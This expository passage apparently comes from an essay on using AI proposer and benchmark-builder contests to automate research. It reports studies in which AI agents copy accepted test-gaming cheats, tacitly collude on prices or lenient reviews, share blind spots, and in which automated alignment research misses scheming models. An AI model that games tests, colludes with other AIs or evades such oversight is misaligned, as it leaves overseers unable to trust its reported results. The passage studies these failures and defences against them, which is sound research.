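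Language models don't need the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told pricing agents to maximize long-term profit, without mentioning cooperation or saying that the competitor was a computer. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and later tests with GPT-5.2 gave the same result. The researchers then rewound some sessions and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about price wars seems to be part of the cause. Small differences in the instructions also changed how high prices went. A builder's instructions could have a similar effect, for example if they emphasize a good long-term working relationship.

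These experiments show that AIs can reach a mutually profitable outcome without communicating, but they don't show how likely this is in research. In a market, each firm can see the other's price, so it knows at once when the other stops colluding. In research, though, a proposer may not be able to tell a lenient test from a thorough one that found no problems.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Shared blind spots require no incentive at all. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect AIs to make more similar mistakes than human researchers do, because they may share weights, training data and training methods. One way to measure the overlap is to ask how many independent judges a panel of AIs is worth:

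effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges, and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The panel is equivalent to n independent judges if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), and to a single judge if they always make the same errors (ρ = 1). The formula comes from survey statistics, where it gives the number of independent answers whose average would be as reliable as the average of n correlated ones.

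Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged 1,000 sentence pairs of the kind used in natural-language inference, and Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. On a second task, choosing the better of two chatbot replies, the correlation was 0.440 and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

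All nine models were wrong on 51 of the sentence pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges with the same individual error rates. Adding more judges would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.391 even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

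Some of the answers counted as shared errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, and the models may have had good reasons to side with the minority. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent judges. The models Kohli tested are also fairly old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) later studied ten open-weight judges and found a lower correlation of 0.206, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Neither study tested builders, whose task of choosing what to photograph is different from labelling a given sentence pair. Two AIs' blind spots might overlap more or less on that task.

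### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad habits from results that a referee has already accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct program failed. The rules forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete honestly. In the team experiments, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, most of them labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

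When the file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The same kind of agent cheated 7% of the time when working alone. But susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take an acceptance as permission, or the file may show them a method that works when every honest program has failed. The results give some support to both. Agents copied identical code much more often when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected", which suggests they took acceptance as permission. But they often copied rejected cheats too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

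The spread of cheating was much easier to stop before a cheat had been accepted than afterward. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% did if it had been accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

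All of these agents were teammates, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results apply more directly to a group of proposers than to a proposer and a builder with opposing goals. But a referee that publishes every accepted claim with its code would give both sides a similar file. Proposers could learn which exaggerations the referee accepts, and builders could learn how little testing is enough.

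### Drexler's argument and the replies

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people can prevent collusion even among AIs much more capable than themselves. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument: collusion is easy when there are few AIs, they have similar histories and goals, they communicate freely, they make repeated decisions that everyone can observe, and their plan can survive a defector. It is hard when many different AIs communicate only through narrow channels and make one-off decisions, and a single defector can expose them all. Drexler adds that these last conditions are good engineering anyway, since people who want reliable answers will naturally ask several different systems and have others criticize the results.

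The basic contest does badly by this standard because it has only two sides, they meet repeatedly and see each other's submissions, and both may use the same model.

Critics reply that if twenty AIs far smarter than people could all gain by cooperating, it would be rash to assume that people had managed to prevent it. The AIs could cooperate even with different goals, as long as those goals weren't exact opposites. They might not need to communicate either, if each could predict what the others would do. Others point out that people would probably stop using an AI they had caught deceiving them, so each AI has a reason to expose the others first. A middle position is that a large, carefully designed group of AIs might resist collusion, but two unconstrained opponents probably won't as they become more capable.

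Experiments on today's agents can't settle what much smarter ones would do, but the existing results suggest that adding more AIs is not enough by itself to prevent collusion. In Vaid's experiments, one planted cheat spread through networks of 256 agents because they could read their neighbors' code. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Drexler's narrow channels may therefore matter more than the number of AIs.

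### Which remedies address which problem

Keppo and colleagues tested several kinds of diversity directly, using pricing agents built on language models:

| Agents setting prices | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less market data | 7% |
| One language model, one simple learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |
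| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Differences in goals, information and algorithms all weakened cooperation, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow. But Fish and colleagues report that high prices persisted in their study when the firms used different pricing agents, so diversity does not reliably prevent tacit leniency.

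Using models from different companies does even less about shared blind spots. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated only slightly more within a model family than between families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. A panel with one judge per family was worth 1.93 judges, slightly less than the full panel of nine was worth. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a slightly more encouraging result. Two judges that differed only in the random numbers used in training had more similar errors (0.36 to 0.39) than different models did on average (0.24). A referee could test candidate builders on the same set of settled claims and choose one whose mistakes overlap least with the proposer's, instead of choosing by company.

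Removing shared history works better against tacit leniency. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained pricing programs with opponents they hadn't trained with and stopped them from learning further, the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level fell by 80%. In the formula, a side that will never meet the same opponent again has a δ of zero, so it gains nothing by being lenient now. But the effect may wear off. When Calvano and colleagues also gave their programs new opponents but let them keep learning, cooperation partly recovered, so a referee should change the pairings regularly.

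A fresh start can also stop a bad habit from carrying over. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. But a builder with no memory can't use what it has learned about earlier methods, which seems to have helped in Ke and colleagues' contest. The referee could keep the old tests and pass them on without saying who wrote them. Even without any history, two copies of the same model might be lenient with each other if each expects the other to behave as it does. Changing partners also can't remove a blind spot that both AIs acquired in training.

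A bounty for exposing the other side makes turning strict more attractive. In the numerical example, if δ is 0.5, a one-time bounty of just over one point is enough to end the leniency. If δ is 0.9, it takes more than 33 points, because the side that turns strict gives up so many profitable rounds. Bounties can therefore be much smaller when the referee also changes the pairings. They could also break an explicit agreement by giving each party a reason to report it first. But they reward false accusations too, so the referee should award them only after a rerun confirms the fault. A bounty may make a builder search harder, but the builder will still miss faults that it doesn't recognize as faults.

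If outside solvers, meaning models that neither side controls, all score close to 100% on a test, the builder has made it too easy. These solvers are less useful against a blind spot they share, because models that also recognize boats by the water around them will do well on the same faulty photographs.

Human spot checks can help with all three problems, because people can notice a weak test whatever the reason for it. Suppose people examine a random 5% of rounds and always recognize a lenient one. Over 50 lenient rounds, they have a 92% chance of catching at least one. If they recognize leniency only half the time, the chance falls to 72%. Penalties also help. If each side loses 60 points when people catch a lenient round, a 5% chance of being caught lowers c from 7 to 4 and raises the threshold for δ from 0.43 to 0.86.

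These figures depend on people being able to recognize a bad test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if AI research is optimized for human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those people are least likely to catch. Reviewers who check only the photographs' labels could examine every round and still not notice that all the boats are on water. A referee could measure how much the checks miss by inserting claims with known faults and counting how many get past both the builder and the human reviewers. That would give an error rate only for the kinds of fault people already know how to plant.

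## How the contest could stall

Even if both sides compete honestly, the contest can stall. The kind of stall that machine-learning researchers know best is saturation.

### When the leaders score the same

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is. They chose 60 text benchmarks for language models, many of them from the reports that AI companies publish with new models, and compared the top five scores on each:

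ratio = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that difference

saturation index = exp(−ratio²)

The index is 1 when the five leaders tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them becomes too large to be due to chance. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or higher, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated.

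That number depends heavily on how the study accounted for benchmark size. The benchmarks had from a few dozen to several hundred thousand items. To keep the largest ones from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of items. Suppose the five leaders on a test of 10,000 photographs score between 87% and 90%. The formula treats the test as 100 photographs and gives an index of 0.64, not far below the threshold. If it counted all 10,000, the index would be practically zero. When the team counted every item, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band out of five. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

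Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping test data private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, although this comparison is uncertain because the crowdsourced ones were older on average. Larger tests were also less saturated, partly because the index depends on standard error, which is smaller for larger tests.

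The leading methods can also tie well below the maximum score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and their index can't distinguish it from saturation because the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling. They mention SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, where many of the tasks models kept failing had tests that rejected correct programs. If the leaders in the photograph contest are stuck at 60%, the referee should have someone look at the photographs every method gets wrong before asking the builder for harder ones.

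A flat score can later jump, so it doesn't prove that progress has stalled. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results on 3,765 benchmarks for vision and language. Only about half had results from three or more dates, so many benchmarks were hardly used. For 654 benchmarks with longer records, the team sorted 1,079 curves of the best score over time by shape. The score rose steadily in 460 of them, and rose early and then levelled off in 378. In the other 241, or more than a fifth, it stayed nearly flat and then jumped.

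Two benchmark developers at Epoch AI, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, are less worried about saturation. Burnham argues that even a benchmark that models master on the day of its release is informative, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a number. Adamczewski favors tasks that can be made harder without being redesigned. In his benchmark MirrorCode, an AI is given a program's documentation and a copy it can run but not read, and must write a program that behaves identically. The originals range from tiny utilities to programs of roughly 100,000 lines. Even so, models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. A builder could similarly make photographs harder by gradually blurring or shrinking them, but this only delays saturation on that one kind of difficulty.

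### Adding the current model's mistakes

Another response to saturation is to keep adding examples that the current model gets wrong, as Adversarial NLI and Dynabench did. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) proves that when models are trained on such a growing collection, the guaranteed improvement can end after three rounds.

In their model, each round has three steps:

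1. Model builders train a classifier that gets at most a small share ε (epsilon) of the current collection wrong.
2. Annotators find everything that this classifier gets wrong among all the cases that matter.
3. The organizers mix these mistakes in equal parts with the original data and the mistakes from each earlier round.

At the end, all the classifiers vote on each case and the majority wins.

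If training were perfect, three classifiers would be enough to get every case right. The second would learn to handle the cases the first got wrong, and the third would learn to handle the cases either of them got wrong. No two would fail on the same case, so the majority would always be right.

With imperfect training, the mistakes can overlap slightly. Suppose each classifier gets 1% of its collection wrong, and the original data is representative of all the cases that matter. Half of the second collection consists of the first classifier's mistakes, so the second classifier can repeat at most 2% of them, which is 0.02% of all cases. Working out the other two pairs in the same way and adding them up gives

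error of the vote ≤ 11ε²

The vote is therefore wrong on at most 0.11% of cases, compared with 1% for a single classifier trained on the original data.

More rounds may not improve on this, because every new set of mistakes makes the older sets a smaller part of the collection. Once there are 100 equal parts, a classifier with an error of 1% could be wrong on every example in one of them. Shirali and colleagues prove that the error of the vote can stay at ε²/8 or above, however many rounds there are and however the organizers weight the data and the votes.

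That is a worst case, so some benchmarks may still reach an error far below ε², but nobody can guarantee it. To see how often the problem arises, the researchers simulated the process 100 times on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI. They kept only examples that an earlier model had classified correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. The error levelled off above zero on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the runs that started badly tended to stay bad. But the models were small, and the simulations only changed the weights of existing examples, so they don't show whether new data would have restarted progress.

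Most of the theory's assumptions are generous. It assumes unlimited data, annotators who miss nothing, correct labels and the existence of a perfect classifier, so a real benchmark should do worse. But the theory also holds ε fixed, whereas a proposer could reduce ε by finding a better training method. It also applies to models that train on the collected mistakes. If the referee uses the builder's tests only for scoring, the problem arises less directly, when proposers develop their next methods on the old tests.

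Bad labels make things worse. Suppose the photographs fall into two categories, 5% of them have random labels, and the model gets 1% of the rest wrong. The model will disagree with half of the random labels, or 2.5% of all photographs, while its real mistakes come to just under 1%. Nearly three-quarters of the "mistakes" that annotators add would be bad labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that when random labels are more common than training errors, they eventually make up a substantial part of the collection. A referee could detect this by having people relabel a sample of each round's new items and checking whether their labels differ from the originals more often from round to round.

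The researchers also analyzed a more complex design that runs the three-round process three times. The vote from each run is treated as a single classifier, whose mistakes go into the starting data for the next run, and a final vote combines the three. This reduces the error from the order of ε² to the order of ε³. If ε is 1%, and ignoring constants, the error falls from one case in ten thousand to one in a million. The design takes nine rounds of data collection, and adding another layer would take 27. At the time, no dynamic benchmark had gone beyond 20. An AI builder could probably run 27 rounds, but the guarantee would still hold only if it found the model's mistakes across the whole range of cases.

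### Going around in circles

Two sides can also keep responding to each other without making progress. A simple example is a game with two numbers, x and y. One player chooses x to make the product xy as small as possible, and the other chooses y to make it as large as possible. The only point where neither can gain by moving is x = 0, y = 0.

Suppose both players repeatedly take a small step in whichever direction helps them, given the other's current position:

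new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

From (1, 0) they move to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299). The square of their distance from the solution grows by 1% with every step:

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01 × (x² + y²)

After 100 steps, the two players have circled the solution about one and a half times. Their distance from it has grown from 1 to about 1.64, even though each responded sensibly to the other at every step.

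When the players take turns, they stop spiraling outward but keep circling the solution. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that their distance from it stays within limits but never shrinks to zero. The average of all their positions so far does approach the solution, which suggests that keeping a record of the past can help. In *Training GANs with Centripetal Acceleration* (2019), adding a correction to each step brought the players to the solution with the same step size of 0.1.

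This game matters because the two networks in a generative adversarial network learn through the same kind of steps. According to *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019), games of this type capture the difficulty of training such networks and can represent some very simple ones. The network that makes fake images may keep switching to whatever the other network currently misses, without its images getting any better overall. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to these networks, notes that simultaneous steps settle down in some games, and that no theory predicted whether they would for these networks. The xy game therefore shows that two competent opponents can keep circling without making progress, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

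In the photograph contest, a proposer could go in circles by adapting each new method to the builder's latest test. Here are some invented scores:

| Method | Blurred photos (round 1) | Dark photos (round 2) | Tilted photos (round 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 85% | 70% | 75% | 77% |
| Round 2 | 75% | 85% | 70% | 77% |
| Round 3 | 70% | 75% | 85% | 77% |

Each new method beats the previous one by 15 points on the latest test, so a referee who looks only at that test sees rapid progress. But the average never changes, and if the builder goes back to blurred photographs, the method from round 1 will win again. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, used simple number games to illustrate how a player's apparent performance can differ from its performance on an outside measure. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) lists cycles of this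 kind among the documented problems in research on competing populations of programs.

The referee can detect a cycle by running every saved method on every saved test, as in the table. Zong and colleagues recommend this historical cross-play for any system whose parts evolve together. A referee that already works in epochs could do it between epochs. The remedy is to run each new method on the old tests as well as the latest one, which would have shown that neither 15-point gain was real progress.

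### A growing archive of opponents

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy on Core War, a 1984 programming game. The players are short programs called warriors, which share a simulated computer's memory and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior can overwrite any part of the memory, including its opponents' code. The aim is to make the opponents crash while continuing to run.

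The researchers, from MIT and the company Sakana AI, had the language model GPT-4.1 mini write and modify the warriors. They first ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the resulting warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones. But the average warrior beat or tied with only 27.9%, because each had specialized in its own opponent. A method tuned to a single benchmark could easily have the same weakness.

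They then ran 96 searches with several rounds each. In the full version, every new warrior had to do well against all the earlier winners, while in the version with the shortest memory it faced only the latest one. The team counted cycles, meaning sets of three warriors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The full version produced 77% fewer cycles than the version with the shortest memory.

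The warriors also became better in general, beating or tying with a growing share of 317 held-out human warriors from round to round. That share rose with every length of memory, including the shortest, so the archive clearly reduced cycling, but cycling hadn't stopped progress in this game. Ke and colleagues' packing and routing contest gives stronger evidence that an archive improves the end result.

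An archive can also slow the contest. As it grows, each new opponent has less influence on the overall score, just as old mistakes become a smaller part of the collection in Shirali and colleagues' model. In Core War, the warriors' behavior changed less in later rounds, and Kumar and colleagues attribute this partly to the growing archive. A referee could limit this by dropping old tests that every recent method passes easily, and bringing them back occasionally to check that newer methods still pass them.

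In Core War, as in the packing contest, software settles every result, so the archive can't contain a faulty test. An archive of research tests can include faulty ones, which each new method then has to satisfy too, so the referee needs to check old tests before making them permanent.

### When one side always wins

The builder may also become so much stronger or weaker than the proposer that the results carry no information. Researchers who study competing populations call this disengagement. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) demonstrates it with two populations of 25 strings, each with 100 digits that all start at zero. When two strings meet, the one with more ones wins. The strings that win most often reproduce, with occasional random changes. Selection uses only wins and losses, not the number of ones. Random changes produce a one 75% of the time in the favored population,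 called parasites, and 50% of the time in the other, called hosts. The parasites correspond to the builder's tests.

While the two populations overlap, the better strings in each win more often, so both improve. But once every parasite has more ones than every host, all the parasites have perfect scores and all the hosts have zero. Selection then becomes random, and random changes gradually undo both sides' progress. In a typical run, this happened between generations 150 and 175 and again between 250 and 500. The stronger side also got worse, because all its strings won every time and selection could not favor the better ones.

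Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy is to stop giving the most reward to the harshest parasites. Let x be the number of wins a parasite has, as a share of the wins of the most successful parasite:

reward = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

The reward is highest when x equals λ (lambda). If λ is 0.75, the parasite with the most wins gets 0.89, while one that wins three-quarters as often gets 1. If λ is 0.5, the formula becomes 4x(1 − x), which has the same shape as the reward p(1 − p) for a benchmark builder. With λ at 0.75, both populations stayed engaged for the whole run and remained at a high level.

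Greater leniency, set by a lower λ, keeps the populations closely matched, but they tend to settle below the best possible level because the parasites push less hard. *Dynamically Adapting Parasite Virulence to Combat Coevolutionary Disengagement* (2008) reports that adjusting the reward as the populations evolve finds the best solutions under a much wider range of conditions than any fixed setting. Nearly all of this evidence comes from toy problems, although *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) suggests that leniency also helps with designing sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order.

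Disengagement is the easiest stall to detect, because nearly every method fails the builder's tests (if the tasks are impossible) or nearly every method passes them (if the tasks are as easy as those in the early SilentTrain versions). Mixing easy and hard tasks is a sensible precaution. If the builder's 5,000 photographs range from very easy to very hard, some of them will probably distinguish any two methods, even when one is much better. The SPICE results, which favored questions of middling difficulty, are consistent with this.

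An even contest can still be unhealthy. In a second game, hosts had to match either the ones or the zeros in a parasite's digits, depending on the parasite. To encourage variety, Cartlidge and Bullock divided the credit for beating a parasite among all the hosts that beat it. The hosts split into two groups of specialists, one for each half of the game. Together they won about half of their contests, but no host learned to play both halves. The researchers call this a mediocre stable state. Making the parasites more lenient (λ = 0.5) eventually led the hosts out of it and toward a general strategy.

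A group of proposers could get stuck in the same way if one agent's method handles only dark photographs and another's handles only blurred ones. Their combined record would look like a close contest with the builder. The referee can detect this by scoring each method on all the tests instead of pooling the group's results.

### Deciding that a contest has stalled

Some slowdown is normal. Zong and colleagues combined progress curves from published systems whose parts evolve together, and found that gains shrank toward the end. They scaled each curve by its own largest improvement and left out systems that never improved, so the result shows the usual shape of progress but not how much improvement to expect.

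A long run of rounds without a confirmed improvement can also be bad luck. Suppose one round in ten normally produces an improvement that holds up on a test neither side wrote. Twenty rounds in a row without one would still happen about 12% of the time, and 30 in a row about 4%. A referee should therefore decide in advance how long to wait, keeping in mind that some benchmarks in Ott and colleagues' data stayed flat for a long time before the score jumped.

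If the contest has probably stalled, fresh outside material is worth trying early. SPADE's builder, for example, got stuck on a single game when it had no outside documents. In the photograph contest, the new material might be pictures from a new country or a different kind of camera. But new material can't help if the builder can't make use of it. In the SilentTrain run, the tasks became much harder only after a person gave advice on constructing them.

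People may also be better at thinking of what to test. Epoch AI runs a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check, and Burnham says the bottleneck is coming up with ideas for problems, which AI systems weren't very good at. That may change quickly, given how fast models have improved at mathematics. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for robots and other agents that act in an environment, forecasts that in the near term people will define what to measure and approve updates, models will propose tasks, and programs will check that the tasks can be solved. It also recommends saving a snapshot of each benchmark version so that results stay comparable.

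Sometimes the contest should stop. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news when a test is valid and models have mastered the task. If the leading methods remain tied near the maximum score on harder photographs, pictures from new sources and tests designed with human advice, the task is probably solved. More rounds would then measure only noise, and the computing would be better used on a different question.

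## What the contest cannot decide

Somebody has to choose the question, and the contest gives little help with the choice. The referee can establish that the new loss function beats the old one by two points on fresh photographs, but not that these photographs resemble the ones people need sorted, or that the gain was worth a month of computing.

Suppose a port wants to count boats with a camera on its pier. A benchmark-building AI could photograph the harbour and find that benchmark scores are a poor guide to accuracy there, which would be evidence of low construct validity. But it would look there only because a person had said that the harbour was what mattered. A person would also have to decide whether a week of photographs in June represents the harbour in January. Every check of a test compares it with some other measurement, which then needs checking too. This process stops when somebody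 makes a judgement, or when the port's staff notice that the counts are wrong.

### Research that can't wait for the outcome

In alignment research, waiting to notice errors could be disastrous. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe to use. The agents' research feeds into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI is scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming, the plan could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

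The argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though some are still easy to supervise, since anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define one. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Deciding what an honesty test shows about a much more capable AI is probably one of these. Researchers can't safely put that AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they measure proxies and then judge how informative the proxies are. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a forum post, describes this as a trade-off in which the most direct feedback is often the least safe to collect.

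Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers can see 80. If training on the reviewers' approval removes 90% of the visible mistakes and none of the others, 28 remain, and the reviewers can't see 20 of them. The reviewers see 90% fewer mistakes, but the total has fallen by only 72%. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the file name of a scheming test, where the model under test might read it. They also warn that errors spread further once agents define their own measures of success, as benchmark builders do, because all later research that optimizes against a flawed measure inherits the flaw.

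Even sound papers can add up to a false conclusion. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, which is a probability of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is still a one-in-five chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The probability is then

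0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

or about a hundred times higher. The formula for the effective number of judges might not reveal the problem, because it uses only correlations between pairs. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated.

Most sciences recover from such mistakes. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether. They gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, and the delay harmed nobody. But a company that trusts an overconfident safety assessment could release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error.

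This argument doesn't establish how often such errors would occur, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's agents' errors are fairly easy to catch. But the contest has no obvious protection against the errors they describe. Even if the builder refutes a paper's claim about a proxy, everyone may still be wrong about what the proxy means.

### Failures with a good benchmark

Chen and colleagues, who had agents train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small models, reply to this argument by writing that in their study, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works." This is a good answer for failures that researchers already understand well. An agent can't use persuasion to change a score that a separate program calculates, and the gains mostly carried over to an audit that the agents hadn't optimized for.

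People still had to choose the benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, the team read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. It also required the untrained model to score between 5% and 90%, since a score near zero might mean the model lacked an ability, not that it behaved badly. These are fuzzy judgements, though probably much easier to supervise than an overall safety assessment.

In one of the team's smaller experiments, an extra agent working on two of the failures could use only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. These methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks. In the audit, though, the novel method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The benchmark scores alone did not reveal these differences, which could be due to chance because there were so few runs.

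Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that they didn't test whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks. A new or rare failure has no benchmark, so agents have no test to measure their improvements against. Other failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, which would make each trial slow. A benchmark builder could help by quickly writing tests for new failures, but somebody has to notice the failure first.

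### Experiment, proof and argument

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can check it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they check a proof, or ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, they have no experiments or proofs to rely on and can only think about the arguments. The category depends on the available checks, not on how abstract the ideas are. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

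Much alignment research is normal science by this definition. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it because people have a good record of evaluating such work. They have a much weaker record of evaluating conceptual research, as the lasting disagreements in philosophy suggest. A safety case, the argument that a particular AI is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

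The contest between proposer and builder suits the first category best. It can also address questions in the second when a builder turns an objection into an experiment. It can't settle questions in the third, because the referee would have nothing to run.

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical work first, then using it to improve how conceptual work is checked. For example, researchers could plant a subtle error in a philosophical argument, choose people who miss it, and test whether AI assistance helps them find it. They could also keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce those results. Agents could run huge numbers of such experiments, and a benchmark builder would be well suited to designing them.

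A checking method can work on every problem with a known answer and still fail on the ones that matter. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly measure whether performance carries over to tasks that can't be evaluated. They add that existing methods for breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, including debate between AIs, have no good way to recombine correlated evidence. Carlsmith agrees that it is unclear how much these methods will achieve. The proposal still seems worth pursuing, since people already use unaided judgement on conceptual questions and even a modest improvement would help. But good results on planted errors wouldn't justify handing over the real decisions.

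A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay argues that work on making AI more capable is eventually judged by objective measures such as revenue, while alignment work relies on human judgement, which may be wrong. If so, capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

### Sound results that nobody wanted

A result can also pass every test and still not be worth having. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that differs from what it was built for. An agent running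 Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own use of the model and separate credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result.

Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and the engineering, and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

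Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted, and supplied code to reproduce their results. A benchmark builder could have challenged the sweeping conclusion about changed data by finding a method that worked, but it would have had much weaker grounds for challenging a small claim that was true and uninteresting.

Criticism may even have pushed the agents toward such claims. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. A contest that penalizes exaggeration could have the same effect, because trivial claims are the safest to defend. Rewarding the proposer for the size of a confirmed gain helps only if someone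 has already chosen a score worth raising.

The evidence comes from just two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, but stronger models have come out since.

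AI-chosen questions have had a similar reception. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers read five papers that agents had written on questions they had chosen themselves. The reviewers' average scores were 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they thought the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design. This evidence is weak because it relies on AIs to judge whether research is worthwhile.

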